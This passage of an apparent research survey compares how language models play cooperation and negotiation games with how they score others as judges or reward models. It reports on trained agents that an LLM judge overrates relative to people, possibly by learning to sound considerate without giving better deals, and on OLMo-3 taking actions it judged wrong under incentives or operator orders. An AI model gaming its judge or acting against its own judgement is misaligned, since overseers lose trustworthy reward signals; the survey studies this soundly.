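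Giving an assessment doesn't directly change an agent's payoff, but the assessors still have a stake in the game. A recipient has just gained 5 units or nothing, and the tone it chooses may affect how the other agents behave later. The prompt also tells every agent that only its own payoff matters and asks it to work out which tone would serve that payoff best. In one example, o4-mini writes that praising a donor supports a norm of generosity, which will bring it more donations in future. A judge outside the game would receive no donations, so it might not have this reason to praise the donor or criticise defectors.

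Some assessments were also factually wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor who had defected as a cooperator, and Qwen3-235B condemned one who had cooperated as a defector. Zhu and colleagues count such messages as untruthful gossip, which their agents could often detect by checking it against their own experience. These messages make a model's standards harder to measure, because praise for a defector may show that the model approves of defection or only that it misread the move.

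Zhu and colleagues report the tone of the assessments by what the donor did and by whether the assessor was a chat or a reasoning model, but not by whether the assessor had itself been cooperating or defecting. The game's records allow that comparison, because every agent's last move as a donor comes before its next message as a recipient. Sorting the messages by that move would show whether cooperating agents praise cooperation and criticise defection more than defecting agents do. This would work only for models that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, such as Kimi-K2 (73% cooperation) and Qwen3-235B (69%). DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode cooperated every time in the endless game with messages, so there were no defecting assessors to compare and no defectors to assess.

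## Language models as reward functions and judges for negotiation and competition

If how cooperatively a language model plays games also affects how it scores others, that would shape any negotiating agent trained on its scores. Experiments with such agents show how closely a judge follows the objective it is given.

### Training a negotiator on yes-or-no answers

In Kwon and colleagues' method, the user writes the objective once, before training, either as a description or as a few labelled examples. GPT-3 then judges whether each episode meets the objective, and the agent learns from this yes-or-no reward before playing the next episode.

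Their most complex test was DealOrNoDeal, a game where two agents, Alice and Bob, divide books, hats and balls. The items are worth different amounts to each agent, and neither knows the other's values. Each can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice learned from GPT-3's answers, while Bob's strategy stayed fixed.

Kwon and colleagues trained Alice separately in four negotiating styles. They defined "competitive" as getting more points than Bob, "push-over" as getting fewer, "stubborn" as repeating the same proposal and "versatile" as never repeating one. They gave GPT-3 the name of the style but not its definition, along with three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation.

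GPT-3's answers matched the definitions 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a small neural network trained on the same examples. The table shows how the resulting agents negotiated.

| Style GPT-3 rewarded | Alice's points minus Bob's | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | +2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | +1.36 | 82% |
| Versatile | +0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 100% |

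With GPT-3 as the judge for both, one agent learned to take almost three points more than its partner and another learned to take almost three points less. GPT-3's labels for the competitive style were nearly perfect, which might have been difficult for a judge that strongly favoured fair division. However, such a preference had little chance to affect the labels, because whether Alice finished ahead of Bob is a matter of fact.

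Kwon and colleagues tested less clear-cut objectives in a small study with ten users, who each chose a negotiating style. Four chose an accommodating style, such as "polite" or "considerate", and four chose a tougher one, such as "ambitious". Each user labelled three example negotiations "yes" or "no". The researchers trained one agent with rewards from GPT-3 based on those labels, and another with every label swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56, so swapping three labels was enough to change what GPT-3 rewarded.

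GPT-3 could also reward an agent for turning down money in the ultimatum game. One user might want the agent to reject any offer below 30% of the total, another any offer below 60%, and a third anything except an equal split. An agent that accepts 40% should get a "yes" for the first user and a "no" for the other two. GPT-3 labelled 91% of decisions correctly on average across such objectives.

Kwon and colleagues did not measure how GPT-3 plays any of these games. Their results show that a judge can reward opposite kinds of play when asked to, but not whether either kind resembles how the judge itself plays.

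### Asking for a choice without an objective

Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcomes two players should select in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When they didn't name an objective, GPT-3's answers were close to random.

When the prompt stated a criterion, such as the greatest total payoff, GPT-3 answered correctly 61% of the time on average. Without a stated criterion, its answers satisfied the criteria 19% of the time, not far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

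Kwon and colleagues report how often GPT-3's answers satisfied each criterion, but not which outcomes it picked. Their results would have revealed a strong preference for the outcomes that are best for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, mutual cooperation satisfies all four criteria: total payoff, equality, the Rawlsian criterion and Pareto-optimality. But the reported figures are averages over four games, and an answer counted as wrong if it included even one outcome that failed the criterion. The results could therefore have missed a mild preference for cooperation, or one limited to the prisoner's dilemma.

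The set-up also differs from scoring one player, because the model was asked to advise both players at once and the agent trained on its answers chose both players' moves. That agent never had to decide whether to exploit a cooperative partner, so even a clear preference for mutual cooperation would not have shown that the rewards could train a player to cooperate.

GPT-3's near-random answers are also poor evidence about newer judges. Pires and colleagues did not state an objective for the models they tested either, yet nearly all of those models consistently approved of people who helped a good recipient.

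### Seven scores for one conversation

A negotiation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents 90 scenarios in which two characters pursue private goals by talking and acting. In one, a man is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, so they cannot both fully succeed.

After each conversation, GPT-4 scored each character on seven scales. The researchers compared its scores with those of human raters on 200 conversations. The last two columns of the table show the correlations, first when language models played the characters and then when people did.

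| Scale | Range | What it measures | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money and other economic gains | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Effect on the relationship and on reputation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
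| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms and laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Failures to keep a secret | 0.22 | Not reported |

A judge that uses separate scales can reward and penalise the same concession. If the seller sells the chair for $80, the goal and material scores should fall, while the relationship score may rise. The cooperation premium could then be negative on two scales and positive on the third, and what the agent learns would depend on which scales the developer chooses.

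When models played the characters, GPT-4 agreed with people most closely about goals and material gains, which concern a character's own success. It agreed less about relationships and much less about social rules, where it often gave higher scores than people did. The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 for social rules, on a scale that goes down to −10. Adding the social rules score to a reward would barely change an agent's behaviour, because almost every conversation already scores near the maximum. Human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no judge could have matched all of them closely.

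### GPT-4 as both player and judge

GPT-4 also played characters in SOTOPIA, so its play can be roughly compared with its judging. Zhou and colleagues had people converse with GPT-4 in 20 hard scenarios without telling them what their partner was. GPT-4 negotiated less firmly than people did. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly that, while people opened at $400. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 usually suggested that each pick a few songs, while people usually insisted on their own choice.

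Yet when GPT-4 scored these conversations, it gave people an average of 5.95 for goal completion and the characters it had played 4.85. It gave higher goal scores to the people who held out, even though it tended to compromise when playing. It rated people slightly lower on relationships (0.60 against 0.70) and social rules (−0.60 against 0), but only the difference in goal completion was statistically significant.

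The scale's definition is enough to explain the result, since a character who compromises usually achieves less of its goal. The comparison is also loose because the remarks about bargaining are based on reading example conversations, not on a measured cooperation rate. It covers only one model, so it cannot show whether models that compromise less would score differently.

### Turning scores into rewards

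A score for a whole conversation does not tell an agent which of its remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* deals with this by having GPT-4o read the complete conversation and rate how much each remark contributed, from 0 to 1. The remark's reward is

r = G × A

where G is the score for the conversation on one scale and A is the remark's contribution. The researchers calculate this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, rescale the results to a common range and average them. They then train a small reward model to predict the average from the conversation up to that point, and train the agent on its predictions.

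The formula makes the reward for a fair offer depend on how the partner responds. Suppose GPT-4o assigns a contribution of 0.8 to a fair opening offer. Before rescaling, the offer earns 7.2 if the conversation goes well and scores 9, but 1.6 if the partner exploits the offer and the conversation scores 2. An agent that often meets exploitative partners could learn to stop making fair offers even if GPT-4o rates them all highly.

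The method improved the agent only when GPT-4o saw the full conversation before rating each remark. The agent trained on those ratings scored 7.81 for goal completion in the hard scenarios, up from 6.76 before reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing what came next, the trained agent scored 6.69.

The researchers also trained agents on one scale at a time. In the table, GPT-4o's scores again come from the hard scenarios.

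| Reward used in training | Goal completion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of GPT-4o's conversations) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal completion only | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship only | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Knowledge only | 6.93 | 2.56 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Training on the relationship score alone raised goal completion as much as training on goal completion did. Training on goal completion alone did not change the relationship score. Zhou and colleagues describe most of the SOTOPIA scenarios as fundamentally cooperative, so getting along with a partner often helps a character succeed. The gain in goal completion may not extend to haggling over the chair, where every dollar the seller gives up goes to the buyer.

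*Sotopia-RL* also had other language models rate the remarks, and the resulting rewards correlated with one another at above 0.7. Judges from different developers can evidently give similar rewards when they follow the same detailed instructions, which limits how much a model's style of play could affect the rewards it gives. Style of play could still have some effect, because at a correlation of 0.7 one judge's rewards account for only about half of the variation in another's. *Sotopia-RL* did not test whether the remaining differences were related to how the models themselves play.

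### Higher scores from the judge than from people

Training on a judge's scores can produce agents that the judge rates higher than people do. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, first on GPT-4's conversations and then on its own. They kept only the conversations that received high goal scores from GPT-4.

On hard scenarios, GPT-4 gave the trained agent 5.71 for goal completion, close to the 5.89 it gave an agent running on GPT-4. Human raters gave the trained agent 4.29 and the GPT-4 agent 5.25, a wider gap. Relative to the human raters, GPT-4 overrated the trained agent by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agent by 0.64.

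If GPT-4 simply favoured its own way of playing, it should have overrated the GPT-4 agent more. A likelier explanation is that picking the highest-scoring conversations also picks those that GPT-4 overrates, and the agent learns to produce more of them.

Human raters found that the trained agent improved on scales not used in the selection. Its relationship score was 1.91 higher than the original Mistral-7B's, and its social-rules score was 1.11 higher. This does not necessarily mean that rewarding goals also encourages good treatment of others, because the agent learned from GPT-4's conversations and may have learned to treat others well from them.

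*Sotopia-RL* shows a similar gap between the judge's scores and people's. Adding relationship and knowledge to the goal reward raised the agent's goal score by 0.60 according to GPT-4o (from 7.21 to 7.81), but by only 0.09 according to people (from 5.80 to 5.89). The researchers conclude that the agent had not learned to exploit the judge, partly because it kept its advantage when five different language models evaluated it. But evaluators can share a bias, and people's scores barely improved. An agent trained on a judge's relationship score could likewise learn to sound considerate without giving its partner a better deal.

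### Choosing the better of two negotiations

Some researchers ask a judge to compare two negotiations instead of scoring each one. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma-3-27B to judge which of two conversations between a buyer and a seller was more favourable to the buyer. In each pair, one buyer used the paper's method of estimating the seller's costs and calculating its own gain. Gemma chose that buyer's conversation about 85% of the time when the other buyer followed a fixed schedule of offers, and usually between 70% and 83% of the time when the other buyer only reasoned before each move.

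The question put to the judge determines whose gain counts. If one buyer pays a price that benefits both sides and another takes nearly all of the seller's profit, the judge should choose the second buyer. Gemma's preference over the fixed schedule was strongest, at 94.4%, in a market where buyers and sellers could deceive each other. The judge's instructions covered the outcome, the budget and the product's features, so a lie that lowered the price could count in the buyer's favour.

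Oh and colleagues also fitted a scoring formula to people's choices between pairs of negotiations. It adds three quantities with roughly equal weights: the buyer's saving relative to what they were willing to pay, how far they brought down the seller's asking price, and how closely the product matched what they wanted. The formula predicted people's choices better than profit alone did (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

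Suppose a seller asks $550 for a camera that cost $400, and the buyer is willing to pay $500. At a price of $450, the saving is 0.5 and the reduction is 0.67, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Both reach 1 at $400, the seller's cost. The best possible deal for a given product under this formula therefore gives the seller no profit, even though the formula reflects what people preferred when they compared negotiations.

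The training method in *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement. Two copies of a Qwen model take opposing positions on a dilemma, such as whether a therapist should report a client's confession when an innocent person is in prison for the crime. After each exchange, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on a plan and, if so, scores their final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a combination of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The reward is zero if they have not agreed after seven exchanges.

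During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of exchanges needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues caution that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. The reward rule gives zero both to a negotiator that rejects a bad plan and to one that refuses every plan. Because the rule sets this reward before the judge scores anything, the agent gets no credit for a justified refusal, even if the judge would have scored it well.

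After training, the researchers compared the models' answers using a second judge, GPT-5.2, which had not been used in the training. Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The two judges broadly agreed. On the conflict questions, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores to the original model for collective agency in 59% to 62% of the remaining comparisons.

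GPT-5.2's verdict also reversed between two criteria that both sound cooperative. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had trained another model on collective agency without any negotiation. On the conflict questions, GPT-5.2 preferred that model to the original 62.6% of the time when judging collective agency, but only 39.8% of the time when judging how well the answer resolved the conflict.

### Labelling without scoring

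A judge can also describe a player's reasoning without rating it. *CoopEval* used GPT-5.2 to check players' written reasoning for 15 possible justifications. Six models, including GPT-5.2, played social dilemmas under rules meant to make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated play or binding contracts. The most common justifications were the player's own gain and reasoning about equilibrium. Reciprocity appeared occasionally in repeated games, and competitiveness hardly ever appeared.

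The players had instructions to maximise their own points, so the emphasis on self-interest is unsurprising. Many players gave selfish reasons for cooperating, which also fits the earlier distinction between cooperating as a means and as an end.

GPT-5.2 can label a passage reciprocal or competitive without implying that one is better, so these labels cannot show whether it favors cooperation. *CoopEval* also measured how GPT-5.2 plays. Like the other recent models, it defected almost every time when the games had no added rules. Asking it for scores as well as labels would have shown whether it still rewards cooperation when it judges.

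A developer could turn the labels into a reward, for instance by adding a point when a player cites the group's welfare and subtracting one when it cites beating the others. The developer would then decide whether cooperation is good, and the judge would only detect it. Kwon and colleagues used yes-or-no rewards that work in much the same way. GPT-3 classifies a negotiation as competitive or not, and the program gives a point for "yes".

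A judge's leaning could still affect the labels in borderline cases. If a player writes that it will "build trust to secure future gains", one judge might label this reciprocity and another self-interest. But a leaning affects labels less than it affects open-ended scores, because the judge chooses between descriptions instead of deciding what is good.

### Rewards computed from the deal

If a negotiation ends in a price or contract whose value is known, a program can calculate the reward without any judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. When buyer and seller agree, the buyer's reward is

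R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost, which the buyer does not know. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 0.75. If the cost is higher than the budget, any deal earns a negative reward. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. Each agent has to state its offers in a fixed format, so a program can read them without what the researchers call "subjective LLM-as-a-judge heuristics".

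Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its whole budget. Other untrained models also tended to put agreement ahead of a good price, and often gave in within a few turns. During training, the buyer first learned to open much lower. Many negotiations then ended in deadlock, until it learned to argue for its low offers and concede when necessary.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. A seller's reward is the value of the final contract to that seller, scaled from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there is no deal. Small penalties apply to badly formatted turns and long negotiations. The seller gets no reward for individual turns, because scoring them would require a judge or a rule about concessions that "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". A seller trained on a judge's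 scores for each turn might learn that judge's idea of good bargaining instead of discovering what works.

This concern assumes that judges favor some strategies over others and that training passes those preferences on to the model being trained. Tabacof and Joglekar did not train a seller with a judge for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results how large the effect would be. Their sellers still developed a definite strategy without one. Sellers based on the two largest models trained at the higher learning rate usually opened by proposing six or more terms at once. Those openings would have been worth about 0.75 to the seller if accepted, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less.

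Computed rewards avoid a judge's leanings, but whoever writes the formula still chooses how to treat cooperation. Both of these formulas count only one side's gain, and they differ in how they treat refusal. The buyer gets 0 for walking away, which is better than accepting a deal above its budget. The seller gets −0.3, which is less than even its least favourable contract is worth, so it always has a reason to agree. A formula could count both sides' gains, but when Piche and colleagues rewarded a model for the players' total payoff, it learned to cooperate in a way that greedy partners could exploit.

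A formula can calculate the value of a price or contract, but it can't measure whether one friend treated another fairly in a conversation about music. A developer still needs a judge for that, and the less precisely the prompt defines fair treatment, the more the judge's own leanings can affect the reward.

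## Whether models act and evaluate alike outside cooperation games

Training shapes both how a model judges and how it acts, so there is some reason to expect the two to match. Researchers have compared what models do with what they approve of in several other areas, including blame for failed tasks and the division of goods. The clearest evidence of a link comes from reward models. Most of the other studies found a gap on average, but that doesn't rule out a link, because models that do more of something may still approve of it more than other models do.

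### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, called the base model, on people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the base model still affects the rewards after this training, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They took ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

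The researchers then looked at words that psychologists had classified under agency (concern with achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (concern with forming and keeping relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, so the models were not simply favouring familiar words.

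The differences between the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the groups overlap a good deal. Llama-based models also favored communion words, but less strongly. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models by checking how likely each one was to produce the same words itself. Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency words and Gemma 2 2B favoured communion words, both before and after the training that turned them into assistants. The researchers also compared the two assistants word by word, using a weighted version of the log ratio behind the implied reward:

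score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q the probability that Llama does. The weight ½(p + q) keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to say. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is about 0.48. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is over four times as large, but the score is almost zero. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had nearly the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

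To test whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. The same amount did not close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did.

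A large gap also remained in Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may help its preferences persist. If so, those preferences could be at least as durable in an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a judge, since it also keeps that ability.

This is good evidence that what a model tends to say and what a reward model built from it rewards can have a common source. However, both measurements used the same questions, whereas a player and a judge get different prompts. The comparison also mainly covers two model families, too few to tell how well one tendency predicts the other.

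Communion and cooperation are related but distinct. A player who cooperates to earn more points later is pursuing its own goals, which is agency. Someone who breaks a rule to help a friend shows communion, possibly at everyone else's expense. Llama-based reward models also ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did on the positive questions, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care and loyalty higher. Either set of values could lead a judge to reward cooperation.

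Pires and colleagues collected models' verdicts on stories about helping, and these do not divide by model family either. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same overall cooperation premium, while Llama 3.3 70B's was far lower. A preference for communion words therefore seems a poor predictor of how a model scores help.

### Producing an answer and approving it

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "generator-validator consistency" for agreement between what a model produces and what it approves. The researchers had a model answer a question, then asked the same model in a separate prompt whether the answer was right. At the time, ChatGPT could answer that 7 + 8 is 15 and then label "7+8=15" false. GPT-4 was consistent about 76% of the time across five tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

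*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later applied a stricter test, comparing how likely a model was to produce each of many candidate answers with how strongly it endorsed them. When Gemma 2 2B had to name the category something belongs to, such as "mammal" for a poodle, the correlation between the two measures was 0.76. It was 0.55 among correct answers alone and 0.45 among wrong ones. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from the model preferring right answers to wrong ones both when producing answers and when judging them.

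How models play and how they judge could likewise look consistent only because most models favour cooperation in both roles. The choice to cooperate also has no correct answer of the kind that makes a model's two responses to a quiz question more likely to agree.

Rodriguez and colleagues narrowed the gap by training models to endorse answers in the same order as they would produce them. For Gemma 2 2B's category answers, the correlation rose to 0.94. On a harder task, replacing a word in a sentence, training made the model more consistent but worse at producing answers. The correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.77, while the accuracy of the answers it produced fell from 78% to 51%.

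### Acting against its own judgement

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may have a reason to do something it would judge badly in others. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested a similar conflict by giving the open model OLMo-3 scenarios with an incentive to do wrong, then comparing the action it chose with the action it judged wrong. In 19% of scenarios, the model took the action it had judged wrong. The rate was 58% when an operator explicitly ordered that action.

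The 19% is hard to interpret alone because the researchers chose these scenarios partly by how the model acted in them, so they compared each scenario with a copy that had the same options but no incentive. In the 88 suitable pairs, the incentive raised the rate by 13 percentage points. In a game, the extra points for defecting could likewise make a model defect even though it scores defectors low. The order had a larger effect than the incentive, which is another reason to discount defection by players told to maximise their own score.

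### Condemning someone for similar reasoning

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve a probability problem and then judge a person who had reasoned in a similar way. They ran 840 conversations with each model. In the problem, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, was told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated the chance again. Both models first rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

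After some unrelated trivia, the model read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. A "Person X" then said that the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales, and Claude's was 1. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people's medians were between 3 and 4.

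Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models used differences between men's and women's occupations themselves and then condemned somebody else for doing so. But the models' own estimates can justify the condemnation. In a separate experiment about a doctor and a nurse, the models almost always put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. If that is true, two people who have both performed surgery must both be doctors, and Person X is wrong.

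The models also answered the surgery question differently from Person X. In a preliminary experiment, each of them said in all 210 conversations that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They were therefore condemning an answer they had rejected themselves, even if they had used similar reasoning about the pilot. The low fairness ratings may still reflect the subject more than the arithmetic, since developers train models to be careful about gender stereotypes.

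The result provides little evidence about whether a model that defects would condemn defectors, because defecting in a game for points is not a comparable taboo. The design is more useful than the finding because it puts a model's conduct and its verdict on similar conduct in one conversation, though this also lets the first answer influence the second.

Another pilot experiment tested whether the verdicts affected what the models did. Each model could give Person X some hypothetical money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 15 cents to one who said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents respectively, although it had rated the first statement poorly. A low score therefore does not always mean that a model will treat the person much worse.

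### Blame as executor and as auditor

Changing a model's role can change its verdict even when the evidence stays the same. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 records of failed tasks with deliberately unclear causes. For example, either a slow server or a mistake in the code could explain why a program timed out. In half of the records, an AI agent worked for a person, and in the other half, one agent carried out another's plan.

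Six models each read every record twice, prompted once to act as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside auditor. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or outside circumstances. Its choice changed with the role in 6% to 39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record.

When a model's answers differed, it mostly blamed circumstances when acting as the agent and blamed the agent when acting as the auditor. Asking twice might change some answers at random, but those changes should go equally in both directions. The table, calculated from the reported results, shows how often each model blamed the agent.

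| Model | Working for a person: as agent | Working for a person: as auditor | Carrying out a plan: as agent | Carrying out a plan: as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model was harsher as an auditor than when judging itself, but the models that blamed themselves more also tended to blame others more. The rank correlation between the two roles is about 0.93 when the agent works for a person and 0.71 when it carries out a plan. With only six models, a correlation as strong as 0.71 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Still, the results illustrate how models can rank similarly in both roles even when the average gap between the roles is large. A developer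 could use models' self-assessments to guess which would be the harshest auditors, but could not assume that a model would judge others as it judges itself.

The carry-over between roles here is probably stronger than it would be between playing and judging, because the model never had to act. Even in the role labelled "agent", it read a finished record and assigned blame, as it did in the other role. A fairer comparison for cooperation would be between a model's verdict on its own defection and its verdict on the same move by another player. Both verdicts are judgements, so they don't measure how often the model defects.

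Li and colleagues also trained a small model to argue from its assigned role, then against that position, and then to reach a conclusion from the evidence. When it judged failures of known cause on financial questions, its verdict changed with the role in 12.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% to 52.7% for three other models prompted to take both roles. Training can therefore reduce the effect of a role on judgement, though this training does not address how a model acts.

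### Dividing goods as a bystander or a recipient

A judge has no stake in a game, so researchers need to know whether a model's judgments of fairness change when it has one. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who value them differently. In one of their examples, A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, while B values them at 35, 40 and 25, and the fairest division depends on which criterion of fairness is used.

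| A receives | B receives | A's value | B's value | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35 | 35 | Equality, with one good left over |
| First good | Second and third goods | 45 | 65 | The best result for the worse-off person |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80 | 40 | The largest total |

The researchers gave each model two problems with the same structure, 100 times each. The model was a bystander in one and one of the recipients in the other. The models' answers to the two problems differed significantly, though not in a consistent direction, whereas people's answers in an earlier experiment did not. When Hosseini and Khanna kept the problem fixed and gave the models the roles of different recipients, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up goods so that others would gain.

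This nearly compares a player with a judge, since only the model's stake in the problem changes. It suggests that developers cannot correct for that stake by assuming that a model is always more selfish as a player. But a recipient in this experiment decides for everybody, as in the dictator game, and need not predict what a partner will do. The model is also asked for the fairest division in both roles, whereas prompts to play a prisoner's dilemma usually include nothing about fairness.

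There was a larger difference between proposing a division and choosing one from a list. In the problem where the model was a bystander, GPT-4o proposed the perfectly equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. People proposed it 32.6% of the time. When the models instead chose from five divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. Across all five problems tested this way, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked it less than 2% of the time and Llama 3 70B less than 1%.

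All four models behaved almost identically when they proposed divisions, although two strongly preferred equality when they saw it and two did not. Part of the reason may be a lack of skill, since a model can recognise a fair outcome that it failed to find. The models' explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to whoever values them most, which rarely produces an equal division.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the player chooses between two given moves, so the difficulty of inventing a move hardly arises. It could matter a great deal in negotiation, where a player has to invent an offer and a judge only has to assess it. If it does, a model's unequal offers as a negotiator would be weak evidence that it would score such offers highly as a judge.

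### Choices from a menu and choices in a game

Simple tests of a model's preferences may not predict how it plays games, even though the model makes choices in both settings. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared how three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) answered 15 such tests, ten established and five new, with how they played three social dilemmas. In the tests, a model chose from a menu of options, such as ways to divide tokens between itself and somebody else. In the games, it played up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it knew.

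The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same formula. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the value of an outcome is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − e|X − Y| + gE

X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. m, e and g measure how much weight the model gives to money, inequality and the environment. a measures altruism. When a is 0, only the model's earnings count, at 0.5 both players' earnings count equally, and at 1 only the partner's count.

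In the donation game, if inequality and the environment have zero weight in the formula, giving up c so that a partner gains b is worthwhile only when a is greater than c/(b + c). When the partner gains twice what the donor gives up, a must be greater than one third.

All three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the menu tests, high enough to make that donation, but close to zero in all three games, which is too low. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. The estimates allow for limited planning and occasional random choices, so short-sightedness is less likely to have been mistaken for selfishness. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their menu answers predicted.

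The models' behaviour was more consistent between games. For models with assigned personalities, preferences and decision habits estimated in one game predicted choices in another at least as accurately, in most comparisons, as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. All three games are social dilemmas, so the result is compatible with Affonso's finding that cooperation poorly predicts bargaining.

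The comparison gives reason to doubt that behavior in games carries over to judging, but it doesn't test this directly. The model could receive tokens in many of the menu tests, so it was choosing for itself, not scoring others. If switching from menus to games can move altruism from 0.5 to nearly zero, switching from playing to judging could plausibly move it too. But all three models shifted in the same direction, and three are too few to tell whether the models that were more altruistic in one setting were also more altruistic in the other.

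The results in the two settings were much closer when Abels and colleagues told the models what to care about. When the intended altruism was 0, the average estimate was 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the menu tests. When it was 1, the averages were 0.93 and 0.96. A clearly stated objective can apparently close most of the gap, just as it can make judges with different leanings agree.

The size of such gaps also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They compared each ranking with the one implied by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the rank correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the questions about values, and the researchers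 excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

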